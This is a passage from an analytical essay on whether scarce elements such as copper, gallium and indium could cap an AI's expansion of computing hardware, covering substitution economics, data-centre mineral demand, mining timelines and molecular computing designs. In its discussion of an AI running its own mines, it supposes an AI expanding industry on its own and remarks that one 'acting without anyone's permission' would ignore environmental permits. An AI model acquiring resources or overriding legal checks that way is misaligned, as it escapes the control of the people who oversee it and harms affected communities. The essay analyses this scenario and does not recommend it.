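| 100 times | 16.8 | 91 | 79 | 91 |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 | 500 | 708 | 906 |
| Without limit | 20 | 1,000 | no cap | no cap |

The first row shows why present experience is a poor guide. After a tenfold expansion, three of the four cases are almost indistinguishable, although only one of those three has a cap.

The supply of a scarce element can come to matter even if the element starts as a small share of costs. The copper in an A100 is worth only about 0.15% of the card's price, but when the elasticity is below 1, the scarce element's share of costs rises as everything else becomes plentiful. In the 5% example, it reaches 34% after a tenfold increase in K and 84% after a hundredfold increase.

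The height of the cap is extremely sensitive to the elasticity. For any elasticity *s* below 1, it is:

**Maximum output = (1 ÷ starting share)^(s ÷ (1 − s))**

With a starting share of 5%, the cap is 2.7 times the starting output at an elasticity of 0.25, 20 times at 0.5, and 160,000 times at 0.8. Nobody could estimate the elasticity for computing hardware precisely enough to locate the cap, so the formula is useful only for showing that a cap is possible.

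The cap also applies only while R is fixed. If an AI doubled its supply of the element, by opening mines or outbidding other users, the cap would double too. The same would happen if the AI needed half as much of the element for the same output. Economists call this kind of efficiency gain *resource-augmenting technical progress*, because it has the same effect as a larger stock.

### Which elasticity fits computing hardware

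For a finished chip design, the elasticity of substitution is practically zero. The factory needs a fixed amount of each material per wafer, and building a second factory does not make up for a missing metal. The formula for the limiting element is based on this fixed recipe.

The factory can become more flexible within months or years by wasting less. For example, better equipment could recover some of the hafnium that chipmakers now lose. In the formula, this amounts to replacing hafnium with machines. But the film still has to cover every surface in the design, which requires a minimum amount of hafnium. Once a factory reaches that minimum, more machines do not help and the elasticity falls back to zero.

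Getting below the floor requires a different design. For example, one design might contain 1% of a scarce metal, another might contain 0.1% but need twice the energy, and a third might contain none but run at half the speed. A builder can't vary the materials within any of these designs but can choose among them. Engineers invent more designs over time, so the elasticity can be much higher over twenty years than over one. Greater engineering skill also raises it by producing more designs, and a highly capable AI might find designs that people never would.

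In his chapter of Smith's book, the economist Joseph Stiglitz explained that the long-run outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution as the supply of the resource approaches zero, which may differ from the elasticity today. Substitution may be easy now but become hard once builders have replaced the element everywhere that it was easy to replace. Substitution that is hard now can also become easy, if the element grows scarce enough to justify switching to a completely different technology.

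Stiglitz also listed the conditions a resource must meet to pose a real problem. It must be limited, essential, and impossible to renew or recycle. There must also be no existing substitute, no possibility of developing one, and no way to use the resource much more efficiently. The last three conditions together are close to premise 3, so to establish that premise, someone would have to rule out future inventions as well as present materials.

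An element is not essential to computing if anyone has built a working computer without it. Processors had aluminium wiring until the late 1990s and silicon dioxide gate insulators until 2007, so neither copper wiring nor hafnium is essential. The cost of returning to those methods would be large but finite. The formula with a constant elasticity below 1 describes such elements badly because it implies that output falls to zero without them.

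A constant elasticity of 1 or more has the opposite fault, because it implies that enough machinery could make a computer with arbitrarily little of the scarce element, even less than one atom per transistor. Ayres made this kind of objection to the economist Robert Solow, whose growth model measured inputs in money and ignored the physical properties of materials. Solow answered a similar criticism by saying that his model was meant to cover a few generations, perhaps 60 or 70 years. Real hardware seems to follow neither extreme. Manufacturers can easily reduce their use of the element over some ranges, then reach a minimum, and then possibly switch to another technology.

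### Four replacements

Four cases from the history of electronics show what engineers lost by switching materials and how long it took. They are all successes, so they probably make substitution look easier than it is.

The Manhattan Project separated uranium isotopes with large electromagnets at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge. The magnets' coils would normally have been copper, but other war industries needed the copper, so the US Treasury lent the project silver instead, 14,700 tons of it according to Y-12's *Our Hidden Past*. Reed's *Bullion to B-fields* reports that between October 1942 and September 1944, contractors melted down over 14,000 tons of silver bars and cast them into coils and heavy conductors.

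The project lost no performance by using silver, which conducts slightly better than copper, and needed no new science. Y-12's *Ivory (soap) Flakes and historic artifacts* reports that the plant kept about 2,000 tons as spare material after the first returns, while the Treasury asked for it back every year. The last of the silver left the magnets in 1970, and Myers puts the total loss at only 0.036%, or about 5 tons.

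**Nickel for palladium, from 1973.** A ceramic capacitor is a stack of thin ceramic and metal layers fired together in a kiln. Palladium survives firing in air, but nickel oxidises. Firing with very little oxygen protects the nickel but makes the ordinary ceramic, barium titanate, a poor insulator. Manufacturers therefore had to develop a new ceramic before they could switch to nickel.

The Japanese company Murata began this work in 1973 and took about eight years to develop the material, according to *Commercialization of MLCC using nickel internal electrodes*, a retailer's account. The incentive was price. In July 1992, Piper's *Electrode Materials for Multilayer Ceramic Capacitors* put palladium at $1,500 a pound and nickel at $3.40. Even so, Japanese manufacturers in the early 1990s used electrodes with at least 80% palladium, according to TTI Europe (2017).

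Donahoe and Hillman (2003), in *Failures in Base Metal Electrode (BME) Capacitors*, reported that nickel-electrode capacitors failed after long periods without power in humidity above 85%, even after passing careful qualification tests. By 2011, DigiKey described nickel as typical below 500 volts, while palladium-silver remained mostly in parts rated for higher voltages. Replacing most of the palladium therefore took between two and four decades, depending on whether the count starts with the first products or the first research.

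In many chip packages, fine wires connect the chip to the metal leads around it. Gold was the standard material because it does not corrode and bonds easily. *The Development of Copper Wire Bonding for Plastic Molded Semiconductor Packages* (Hirota, Machida and Okuda, 1986) describes a way to use copper, which conducts better and costs much less. But copper oxidises in air, and because it is harder than gold, pressing it onto a chip can crack the material underneath (Chiang, 2012).

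Gold still made up about 98% of the bonding wire sold in 2007. Its price then rose steeply until 2011, and by 2013 its share had fallen to about half, according to Silicon Semiconductor. A later estimate put gold's share at 44% of a larger market of over 20 billion metres. These figures imply that gold wire sales fell from about 15.7 billion metres to about 9 billion, while total wire sales grew by a quarter.

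The basic method of copper wire bonding had existed for about twenty years before most companies had a strong reason to use it, and they still had a lot of work to do. Texas Instruments' *TI's journey to high-volume copper wire bonding production* (2014) describes a decade of development and reliability testing by the company and others. Makers of chips for cars waited longer because they lacked data on how well copper lasts, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Rise of Copper Wires in Automotive ICs*.

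In the 2020s, molybdenum began to replace tungsten in flash memory chips. These chips stack hundreds of layers of memory cells, and thin metal strips called word lines control each layer. As the stacks grew taller, the strips became thinner and the resistance of tungsten rose sharply. Lam Research, which makes the machines that deposit the metal, claims that molybdenum reduces word-line resistance by more than 50%, according to Counterpoint Research's *molybdenum the metal enabling next big leap in chip manufacturing*.

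The American memory maker Micron already uses molybdenum in mass production, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Lam Research ushers in new era of semiconductor metallisation*. Borecraft's *SK Hynix's 375-layer NAND brings molybdenum to its word lines* reports that SK Hynix planned to replace part of its tungsten with molybdenum by the end of 2026. Existing deposition methods had been a major obstacle to using molybdenum, and Ashtiani (2026) argues in *Scaling 3D chips with molybdenum-based metallisation* that Lam's new machine overcomes it. Ashtiani is a Lam vice president, so the praise for the machine should be discounted somewhat.

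Chipmakers made this switch for the lower resistance, and it improved performance. It is still evidence that the materials in a chip can change, but it doesn't show that chipmakers would find a replacement for every metal whose price rose.

Engineering skill could shorten some of these delays more than others. A very capable AI might have found Murata's ceramic in weeks. It could not find out as quickly whether a capacitor fails after a year in a damp warehouse, unless it understood the chemistry well enough to trust accelerated tests. Such tests can miss unexpected failures, as Donahoe and Hillman's case shows.

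### Aluminium for copper

The most important substitution for an AI may be aluminium for copper, the metal today's hardware uses most heavily. Aluminium conducts electricity about 60% as well as copper of the same thickness. An aluminium cable therefore needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to match a copper one, but it weighs about half as much because aluminium is less dense. The crust contains about 1,300 times as much aluminium as copper by mass, and since each cable needs half the mass, that is enough for roughly 2,700 times as much cable.

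Power companies have used aluminium instead of copper in overhead lines for about a century, because a lighter cable needs fewer pylons. The substitution went badly in American houses, where builders began to install aluminium wiring when copper became expensive in the mid-1960s. Aluminium forms an insulating oxide, slowly deforms under the pressure of a screw, and expands more than copper when it warms up, so connections loosened and overheated, and some caught fire. Within about ten years, builders had mostly gone back to copper for ordinary household circuits, though they kept aluminium for heavier cables.

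The aluminium in those houses conducted well enough, but the joints failed. Later alloys and connectors reduced the problem. A data-centre builder could use aluminium for large conductors and transformer windings, with carefully designed joints and more room for the thicker metal. Aluminium conducts heat about 60% as well as copper, and an aluminium heatsink would reduce the copper in an A100 from 1,374 grams to about 74.

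Copper is hardest to replace in the smallest wires, where space is tight. Returning to aluminium inside a chip would raise the resistance of the wires by more than half. Aluminium atoms also move more easily under a strong current, which can break a thin wire. But those wires contain very little copper. Most of the copper is in large parts that have room for a bulkier metal. An AI could replace that copper first and save the rest for the chips.

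A slightly larger data centre with aluminium cables would do just as much computing as one with copper cables. Graedel and colleagues found no good substitute for copper, but they rated how well substitutes perform in existing products. An engineer who has to fit a motor into a small space might agree with their rating.

### When the substitute is also scarce

A substitute is little help if it soon runs short too. *The Macroecology of Sustainability* (2012) argues that for most critical resources, every known substitute is inferior, scarcer and more expensive. Graedel and colleagues found that the rare earths and the platinum metals pose a particular difficulty because the best replacement for one of these metals is usually another from the same group, which comes from the same mines.

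A shortage can move from one element to another, as it did with cobalt. In the 1970s, a conflict in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) cut the supply of cobalt, which strong magnets then required. Scientists at General Motors and elsewhere developed excellent magnets from iron, boron and neodymium instead. Neodymium is a rare earth, and China now dominates the supply of such magnets.

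Whether a substitute relaxes the limit permanently depends mainly on how common it is. These are rounded textbook abundances for the replacements above:

| Element replaced | Abundance (parts per million) | Substitute | Abundance (parts per million) | Substitute relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 60 | Silver | 0.075 | 800 times rarer |
| Tungsten | 1.2 | Molybdenum | 1.2 | about the same |
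| Copper | 60 | Aluminium | 80,000 | 1,300 times as common |
| Palladium | 0.015 | Nickel | 80 | 5,000 times as common |
| Gold | 0.004 | Copper | 60 | 15,000 times as common |

Silver could replace copper in the Manhattan Project only because the Treasury had a large idle stock. The world's mines produce roughly 25,000 tonnes of silver a year, about a thousandth of copper output, so silver could never replace copper in general. Molybdenum gives chipmakers a second supply chain, but it is hardly more plentiful than the metal it replaces. The other three replacements moved demand to far more common elements.

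Lists of critical minerals can make the problem look worse than it is, because they include some common elements. *Solutions of Critical Raw Materials Issues Regarding Iron-Based Alloys* notes that niobium or titanium could replace tungsten and vanadium in tool steel, but that both are also listed as critical. It raises the same problem with using silicon to save chromium. This matters to a steelmaker who needs deliveries next year. *Mining of primary raw materials as the critical foundation of ‘sustainable’ metals* adds that supply risks change quickly, so an alloy chosen to reduce risk one year may increase it the next. But titanium and silicon are so common that an AI able to build its own refineries would not run short of either for a very long time.

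The laser is probably the hardest part of a data centre to make from common elements. Decades of work have not produced a practical silicon laser that runs directly on electricity. In 2005, Intel demonstrated a silicon laser that worked continuously, but it needed a second laser to power it. Practical semiconductor lasers for data links still contain gallium or indium, so manufacturers can only replace one scarce metal with the other.

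Even for lasers, a builder has other options, such as using electrical cables over short distances, placing a data centre's processors closer together, or accepting slower links between them. Each laser also needs very little indium. A laser 0.3 millimetres square, cut from a standard indium phosphide wafer, accounts for about 0.2 milligrams of indium, so one tonne is enough for over 4 billion lasers before losses.

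## Which limit binds first with present methods of manufacture

Premise 4 of the scarcity argument is that no other limit, such as energy or factories, stops an AI's expansion before a scarce element does. But an AI that found no substitute for the indium in its lasers might still run out of electricity before it ran out of indium. Before mature nanotechnology, an AI would have to expand with ordinary mines, power stations and chip plants, so whether the premise is true depends on which of these falls behind first.

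### Why only one limit sets the pace

The industry measures data centres by the power they draw. Suppose that in one year the world can make enough memory chips for 25 gigawatts of AI servers, enough transformers for 30 gigawatts, and enough copper for 800. Builders will complete 25 gigawatts. Transformer makers may have long waiting lists and copper may be expensive, but another million tonnes of copper would not add any servers. More memory chips would raise the total, but only to 30 gigawatts, where transformers would become the limit.

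The binding limit is the input that would most increase what builders complete if they got more of it and no more of anything else. Prices are a poor guide to this. The IEA reports that aluminium, copper and tin became a third more expensive between January 2025 and April 2026, but housebuilders and carmakers also bid for copper.

Real builders have a little more freedom than this example allows. If they are short of power, they can pay more for efficient chips, and if they can't get a grid connection, they can burn gas on site. Two or three inputs can then limit construction at the same time, but an input that would allow 30 times as much construction as any other is not one of them.

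### What data centres will need in 2030

The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates how much of several minerals data centre construction will need in 2030, as a share of world use in 2024. The share could reach 2% for copper (512,000 tonnes) and silicon (75,000 tonnes), slightly over 3% for rare earths, and 11% for gallium. In its online summary of the report, the IEA puts gallium at up to 10% of today's supply. All these figures are the upper ends of ranges, and the agency warns that it lacks detailed data on the chips, cooling and storage in different kinds of data centre.

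A year later, the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) left its central projection for data centres almost unchanged. It projects that they will use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, or 3% of world demand, up from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. If construction has also changed little from what was projected, the mineral estimates are probably still about right overall.

New designs for data centres, though, use less copper and more gallium. Nvidia's processor racks drew about 13 kilowatts each in 2020 and now draw 130, and the company has announced racks that will draw 600. To carry that much power, builders plan to raise the supply inside the data centre from 400 volts to 800. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to deliver the same power. The heat lost in a cable is proportional to the square of the current, so a cable with a quarter of the copper loses no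 more power than before. But the new design also needs more electronics to convert the voltage, and some of the best converters use gallium nitride. The 2025 estimate may therefore be too high for copper and too low for gallium.

### Counting the doublings

One way to compare these shares is to count how many times data-centre construction could double after 2030 before it needed everything the world used in 2024:

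**Number of doublings = log₂(1 ÷ share)**

Gallium, for example, starts at 11%. Three doublings take it to 88%, so it reaches 100% after about 3.2 doublings.

| Input | Data centres' share in 2030 | Possible growth at fixed supply | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 11% | 9 times | 3.2 |
| Rare earths | 3% | 33 times | 5.1 |
| Electricity | 3% | 33 times | 5.1 |
| Copper | 2% | 50 times | 5.6 |
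| Silicon | 2% | 50 times | 5.6 |

The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, or double it about every 3.2 years. If construction kept growing at that rate, it would need all the gallium by about 2040, all the electricity and rare earths by 2046, and all the copper by 2048. If an AI doubled construction every year instead, the gallium limit would be reached in 2033 and the copper limit in late 2035.

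Gallium and electricity are only two doublings apart, and electricity and copper are about half a doubling apart. Half a doubling is a small gap for figures this uncertain. If the copper estimate were 50% too low, copper would be level with electricity. The table therefore gives no strong reason to expect electricity or copper to run out before the other.

It also leaves out several things that matter:

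- **Other users.** Data centres could take all the copper only if nobody else used any. If other users kept half, every row would lose one doubling.
- **Design.** Halving the amount of a metal in each data centre adds a doubling. Swapping the A100's copper heatsink for an aluminium one would cut the copper in the card by a factor of almost 19, or 4.2 doublings, although much of a data centre's copper is elsewhere.
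- **Timing.** Builders need metal once, when they build, but a data centre needs electricity for as long as it runs. If construction levelled off, the need for new copper would level off too, while the need for electricity would keep rising with every new data centre.
- **Growth in supply.** Mines and power stations also expand, which postpones the date when demand catches up.

The last of these is easy to add. If supply also grows exponentially, then:

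**Years until demand equals supply = doublings ÷ (doublings of demand per year − doublings of supply per year)**

Suppose an AI doubled its construction every year. Without any new mines, its demand for copper would catch up with world output after 5.6 years. If world output doubled every five years, which would be extraordinarily fast for mining, demand would catch up after 5.6 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or about seven years, a delay of less than a year and a half. When demand grows this fast, the starting share matters less than how quickly each input can expand.

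By that standard, gallium is less worrying than its position in the table suggests. Data centres would need about 100 tonnes in 2030 if the world used about 900 tonnes in 2024, roughly what it produced in 2025. Existing gallium plants could produce another 800 tonnes a year. The bauxite that aluminium producers already use each year contains 20,000 tonnes of gallium, 7.6 doublings above 100 tonnes, although refiners could never recover all of it. Data centres would also use most of their gallium to convert power, which silicon and silicon carbide devices can do too, usually with larger losses than gallium nitride at the same speed.

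Rare earths are even less of a problem for computing itself. Data centres use them mostly in the magnets of cooling fans and hard disks. Fans can use motors without permanent magnets, and flash memory can replace hard disks at a higher price. The table's silicon figure is for refined metal. An AI that needed more could build more refineries, since there is no practical limit on quartz.

Copper is therefore the element most likely to limit production. It is harder to replace, and miners already extract most of it as a main product, so the ores of other metals don't hold a large unused supply.

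### Copper per megawatt and the 2035 deficit

Estimates of the copper in a data centre vary a lot, partly because they cover different equipment. Bateman, a semiconductor analyst at the research company Omdia, estimates that wiring and cooling use about 27 tons of copper per megawatt, but does not say where the figure comes from.

The IEA's figures allow a rough check of Bateman's. In the IEA's central projection, manufacturers add around 20 gigawatts of AI servers a year by 2030. Dividing 512,000 tonnes of copper by 20,000 megawatts gives about 26 tonnes per megawatt. But the 20 gigawatts excludes conventional servers and cooling. If these brought the total to 30 gigawatts, the result would be 17 tonnes. An A100 card alone contains 1,374 grams of copper and draws 400 watts, which is 3.4 tonnes per megawatt. Bateman's figure therefore seems reasonable for a whole data centre, though perhaps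 high.

The 23 million tonnes of copper mined in 2025 would be enough for about 850 gigawatts of data centres at 27 tonnes per megawatt. Running at full power, those data centres would use about 7,500 terawatt-hours a year, almost a quarter of the electricity that the IEA expects the whole world to use in 2030. If an AI got that much copper every year and built data centres with all of it, they would need as much electricity as the whole world is expected to use in 2030 after a little over four years.

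It would need new power stations long before that, and power stations contain copper too. A 2021 IEA report on minerals for clean energy put the amount at about 1.1 tonnes per megawatt for gas plants and 2.8 for solar panels. Solar panels average a fifth to a quarter of their full power, so supplying one megawatt around the clock takes 11 to 14 tonnes, before counting batteries and cables. A shortage of copper could therefore cause a shortage of power. But even at a combined 40 tonnes per megawatt, one year's copper production would be enough for 575 gigawatts, several times as much as anyone plans to build.

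People who worry about copper often cite the IEA's projected deficit for 2035. In 2025 the IEA put this deficit at around 30%, and in 2026 it lowered the figure to 25% because new projects were advancing, particularly in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zambia. *Energy and AI* warned that demand from data centres could widen the gap.

The deficit is the gap between projected demand and the output that the IEA expects from existing and announced mines. Mining companies have nine years to announce more projects, and if those don't close the gap, the price will rise until some buyers use less copper or recycle more. *Global copper supplies won't keep up with demand* quotes the reasons the IEA gave for the gap in its 2025 outlook: declining ore grades, rising capital costs, few new discoveries and long lead times. Of these, only the declining grades and the lack of discoveries have much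 to do with the copper in the ground.

Data centres also contribute little to the gap. If demand for newly mined copper in 2035 were 30 million tonnes, a 25% deficit would be 7.5 million tonnes, about 15 times what data centres will need in 2030. Electricity networks, vehicles and buildings would account for most of the deficit.

Data centres would probably still get their copper in a shortage. According to the IEA, a cutting-edge AI data centre costs $40 million to $50 million per megawatt, including the computers. At the 2025 price of $10.80 per kilogram, the 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt costs about $290,000, less than 1% of the total. If the price of copper tripled, the data centre would cost between 1% and 1.5% more. The increase would affect a plumber or a carmaker much sooner. Bateman reports that data centres are already outbidding traditional industries for copper and aluminium.

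### What holds builders back now

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by the research group Epoch AI, examines four possible limits on training ever larger AI models: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data and the delay in sending signals between processors. None of these is a shortage of an element. Epoch AI found power and chip manufacturing the tightest limits. It expected the main difficulties in chip manufacturing to be advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI processors use.

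That forecast has held up well. The IEA reports that packaging limited the supply of AI chips in 2025 and that memory became a binding constraint around the end of that year. Leading AI systems had less than 150 gigabytes of memory per processor system in 2023 and will have over 1,000 by 2027. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'.

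Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory plants can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year in 2026 and 2027. At 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt, 25 gigawatts takes 675,000 tonnes, about 3% of annual mine production. Copper would therefore allow over 30 times as much construction as memory does, so premise 4 is false for these two years.

Three companies, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, make nearly all of this memory. Bateman accuses them of engineering the scarcity and points to gross margins of 60–70%. The IEA says they are racing to build factories. Both could be true, since the companies have good reason to build while margins are high, but also to avoid repeating past gluts. Either way, the shortage comes from investment decisions made a few years ago and will ease as new plants open.

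Power will probably take longer to sort out. These are the waits that the IEA reports, with its 2021 figure for mines added for comparison:

| Input | Time needed |
|---|---|
| New chip factory | About 2 years |
| Transformer, from order to delivery | 2 to 3 years |
| New cable factory | 3 to 4 years |
| Gas turbine, from order to delivery | About 5 years |
| Grid connection | Up to 5 to 10 years in many places |
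| New mine, from discovery to production | Over 16 years on average |

In the United States, gas is plentiful and cheap to extract, but companies have to queue for turbines to burn it in. In its 2025 report, the IEA calculated that even very rapid growth in data centres would raise the break-even price of American shale gas by less than 1.5% of the expected market price in 2035, provided that producers could anticipate the demand. The shortage of indium phosphide wafers was similar, in that it came from a lack of factories rather than of raw material.

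Some American developers plan to avoid the grid by generating their own power from gas. The IEA finds that they would need to install 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses, because its load varies and generators break down. The agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants by 2030, but doubts that building them is necessarily quicker than waiting for a grid connection, because turbines are in short supply.

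Estimates of construction delays vary. In its 2025 report, the IEA found that about a fifth of the data-centre capacity planned by 2030 could face delays because of the grid. Bateman expects 30–50% of the capacity planned for 2026 to be delayed until 2028, citing only "industry analysis". Plans are an unreliable baseline for both figures, because many developers apply for grid connections in several places and build in only one, or none. In Texas, large new users, most of them data centres, had asked for over 230 gigawatts of connections by January 2026, although the state has never used more than 85 gigawatts at once.

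Money could also be the first limit to bind. The IEA estimates that data centres will require $3.9 trillion between 2026 and 2030, which is more than AI companies can pay from their own funds. The largest ones plan to spend $715 billion in 2026, almost all the cash their businesses generate. Investors who lost confidence could therefore slow construction more than any of the physical shortages. Copper is unlikely to bind first, because $715 billion is nearly three times the value of all the copper mined in a year, and these companies could afford to pay for mines if a shortage of copper were holding them back.

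Local permission matters too. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion.

A shortage of power caps the number of machines, but the amount of computation can still grow as chips become more efficient. The energy efficiency of leading AI processors has improved by 30–40% a year over the past decade. At that rate, an operator with a fixed power supply could double its computation every two to two and a half years by replacing old chips. Each replacement would require a new set of chips but little new copper, since the building's cables could stay and the old heatsinks are easy to melt down and reuse.

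### If an AI ran its own mines and factories

So far the AI has been a customer of human industry. A more capable one might direct its own mines, robots and factories. It could then build memory plants and turbine factories for its own use, without having to persuade investors or worry about a glut. Investors' reluctance and the fear of a glut are limits that now bind before any element does, so premise 4 becomes more plausible as the AI becomes more capable.

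Factories take two to four years to build, and mines take much longer, so mining could become the slowest part of the AI's expansion. Major mines that opened between 2010 and 2019 took over 16 years on average to go from discovery to first production, according to the IEA's 2021 report. Exploration and feasibility studies took roughly 12 of those years, and planning and construction took another four or five.

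An AI could skip much of the first 12 years. It would not need to look for new deposits at first, because geologists have already identified deposits with 1.5 billion tonnes of unmined copper. Many of these have sat idle for lack of a high enough price, a buyer or a permit. Where a deposit needs more study, an AI with enough drilling rigs could drill hundreds of holes at once and analyse the samples the same day. It could also expand existing mines, which already have roads, power and water.

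The delay from permits is harder to estimate. Many countries require surveys of water and wildlife over at least a full year before they allow a mine, and greater intelligence can't shorten that year. But a government that wanted the copper badly enough could waive the surveys, and an AI acting without anyone's permission would ignore them.

Some construction steps also have to happen in order. In an open pit, machines must remove the rock above the ore before they can reach it. In a deep mine, crews dig the shaft first, then the main tunnels, then the side tunnels, and only a few machines fit at the end of each one. When miners use acid to dissolve copper out of heaps of crushed ore, the acid takes months to trickle through. Robots working day and night could probably cut the four or five years to two, and perhaps to one for a simple open pit, but these figures are guesses.

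An AI with a working truck factory could mine enough rock to double the world's copper output once without much difficulty. It would need another 3.3 billion tonnes a year of ore containing 0.7% copper. If each tonne of ore came with three tonnes of waste rock, it would have to move about 13 billion tonnes a year. A truck that carries 300 tonnes and makes 25 trips a day moves 2.7 million tonnes a year, so about 4,800 trucks would be enough. By Skinner's estimate of 120 megajoules per kilogram of copper, producing the extra copper would take less than 1% of the energy the world uses.

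The AI could not double copper production many times. After five doublings, mines would produce 736 million tonnes of copper a year, and at that rate present reserves of 980 million tonnes would last 16 months. The AI would then depend on poorer ore, recycling and substitutes.

### How fast industry could grow

Two works suggest how quickly an AI might reach that point. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, and physical output could rise tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the robots and their factories could double in number about once a year with present technology. The third stage is nanotechnology.

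If only data centres grew tenfold (3.3 doublings), they would need all the gallium produced in 2024 but just a fifth of that year's copper. Davidson and Hadshar, however, describe growth in physical output in general. If everyone built ten times as much of everything with the same materials, the world would need ten times as much copper, or 230 million tonnes a year. At that rate, present reserves would last about four years, and all known and undiscovered copper resources, about 5 billion tonnes, would last 22 years.

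The small shares in the IEA's estimates are reassuring only if the rest of the economy stays roughly as it is. Data centres can grow 50-fold before they need all the copper because the other 98% goes to uses such as houses, cars and power lines. In a general industrial boom, those uses would need more copper too, as would the AI's own robots, power stations and factories.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), asked whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, or roughly 30% a year. They argued that AI workers could multiply much faster than people, which would remove the labour shortage that now holds growth back. They considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. But they listed physical bottlenecks among the open questions that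 ruled out high confidence in such growth.

Output that grows 30% a year doubles every 2.6 years. If copper use grew at that rate from today's level, miners would exhaust present reserves in about ten years and all 5 billion tonnes of resources in about 16. If copper use doubled every year, present reserves would last about five and a half years.

Those dates assume that builders keep using copper as they do now, which is the weakest part of the calculation. An economy that could double its factories in a year could also build aluminium smelters and replace much of its copper. How much further the AI could expand would depend on how easily other materials could replace copper, and on whether it redesigned its machines before or after copper mining fell behind demand. The change would take time, because transformers, motors and connectors designed for copper do not work as well with aluminium.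 An AI that foresaw the shortage could use the new designs from the start.

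## The elements that molecular manufacturing would need

The copper calculations assume machines much like today's. Proponents of molecular manufacturing expect to build very different ones, mostly from carbon. Premise 1 (computers need particular elements) and premise 3 (nothing adequate can replace them) therefore need testing again for these machines.

### The proposed raw materials

According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), Drexler expects mature factories to run on small molecules containing hydrogen, carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. He noted that Intel's latest processor at the time used about a third of all non-radioactive elements, but argued that chipmakers often choose elements to suit current manufacturing methods. For example, solders are complicated mixtures because mixing metals lowers their melting point, and some layers are there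 to keep neighbouring materials from mixing at high temperatures.

He thought far fewer elements would be enough. Copper or carbon nanotubes (sheets of carbon one atom thick, rolled into tubes) could carry current, and silicon, silicon carbide or diamond could serve as semiconductors. His point about barrier layers is only partly convincing. A precisely built chip with copper wires would probably still need a barrier to keep copper out of the silicon, though one with nanotube wires would not, because the carbon atoms bond too strongly to each other to move into the silicon.

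Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit made a similar claim in their 1991 book *Unbounding the Future*. They expected factories to use bulk chemicals such as methanol, ammonia and hydrogen, which cost tens of cents per kilogram. Rare elements, they wrote, "could be avoided, but might be useful in trace amounts". In 2015, Drexler said that a factory need not be restricted to a few elements if others were available. So neither text claims that the best possible computer would contain only common elements.

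Yudkowsky went further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), imagining an AI making microscopic machines that would copy themselves using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. The machines would be made of *diamondoid*, a stiff, diamond-like material built mostly of carbon. A kilogram of diamond would take the carbon from nearly 5,000 cubic metres of air, about the volume of two Olympic swimming pools. Separating that carbon from oxygen requires at least 33 megajoules, and Drexler guessed that real processes might need five or ten times as much, or 160 to 330 megajoules. A kilogram of copper from the ores of Skinner's time required about 120 megajoules.

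But air contains no silicon or metals except as dust. Yudkowsky's machines would have to manage without elements that Drexler's factories could use.

Scarce elements will stop mattering only if common elements can be used to compute, they work about as well as present materials, and somebody can build the machines. The evidence is strong for the first condition and much weaker for the other two.

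### Whether common elements can compute

Ordinary chips already show that common elements can compute, since processors worked for decades with aluminium wiring and silicon dioxide insulators.

Carbon alone could supply several of the parts. A nanotube conducts like a metal or a semiconductor depending on the angle at which its carbon sheet is rolled, so nanotubes could provide both wires and switches. Diamond, also a form of carbon, could provide the insulation.

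A computer can perform logic mechanically, without electricity. Konrad Zuse's Z1, completed in 1938, was a digital computer that calculated with moving metal parts. In his book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler designed a molecular version called *rod logic*. Stiff rods about a nanometre wide slide in channels, and the position of each rod represents a 0 or a 1. Where two rods cross, a knob on one can block a knob on the other, so the second rod can slide only if the first is in the right position. Several rods crossing the same one make a logic gate, and a latch that holds a rod in place stores a bit.

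In *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (2018), Merkle, Freitas and colleagues proposed a simpler design that uses only stiff bars, called links, and joints that let them turn. It has no sliding rods, springs or gears. They combined the links and joints into two devices.

A *lock* consists of two parallelograms joined by a connecting bar. Each parallelogram represents 0 when upright and 1 when leaning. When one leans, it tilts the bar, which jams the other parallelogram, so at most one can be 1 at a time.

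A *balance* is a bar with a joint at each end and one in the middle. If something jams one end, a push on the middle moves the other end. Connecting each end to a lock gives a device that makes a simple decision:

1. An input moves one of the two locks, which jams one end of the balance.
2. A clock mechanism pushes the middle of the balance.
3. The free end moves and pushes an output link. Which output link moves depends on which lock the input had set.

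Each bit has two links, one that moves for 0 and one that moves for 1. Merkle and colleagues combine locks and balances to make a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only if both inputs are 1. Engineers can build any other logic circuit from NAND gates.

Memory also needs the clock. A memory cell has two locks that hold the incoming bit and a third that passes it on. When the clock pushes the cell's balance, the bit moves to the third lock, which sets the input locks of the next cell. The first cell resets only after the next one has copied the bit. A chain of four cells can store one bit when a clock pushes them in turn.

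For a molecular version, Merkle and colleagues suggest carbon nanotubes as links and single chemical bonds as joints. They modelled one part of a gate, a lock that measures about 27 by 32 by 7 nanometres. The lock consists of 87,595 carbon atoms and 33,100 hydrogen atoms, which makes it 97% carbon by mass.

The designers had built no working system, but the logic depends on geometry and works at any size. They also designed a large demonstration model from bolts, pegboard and 3D-printed parts. A complete computer would also need a power source and a way to communicate with other machines, and they suggest electrical or optical devices for input and output. Making all of these from carbon and hydrogen alone would be harder.

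### Speed and energy use

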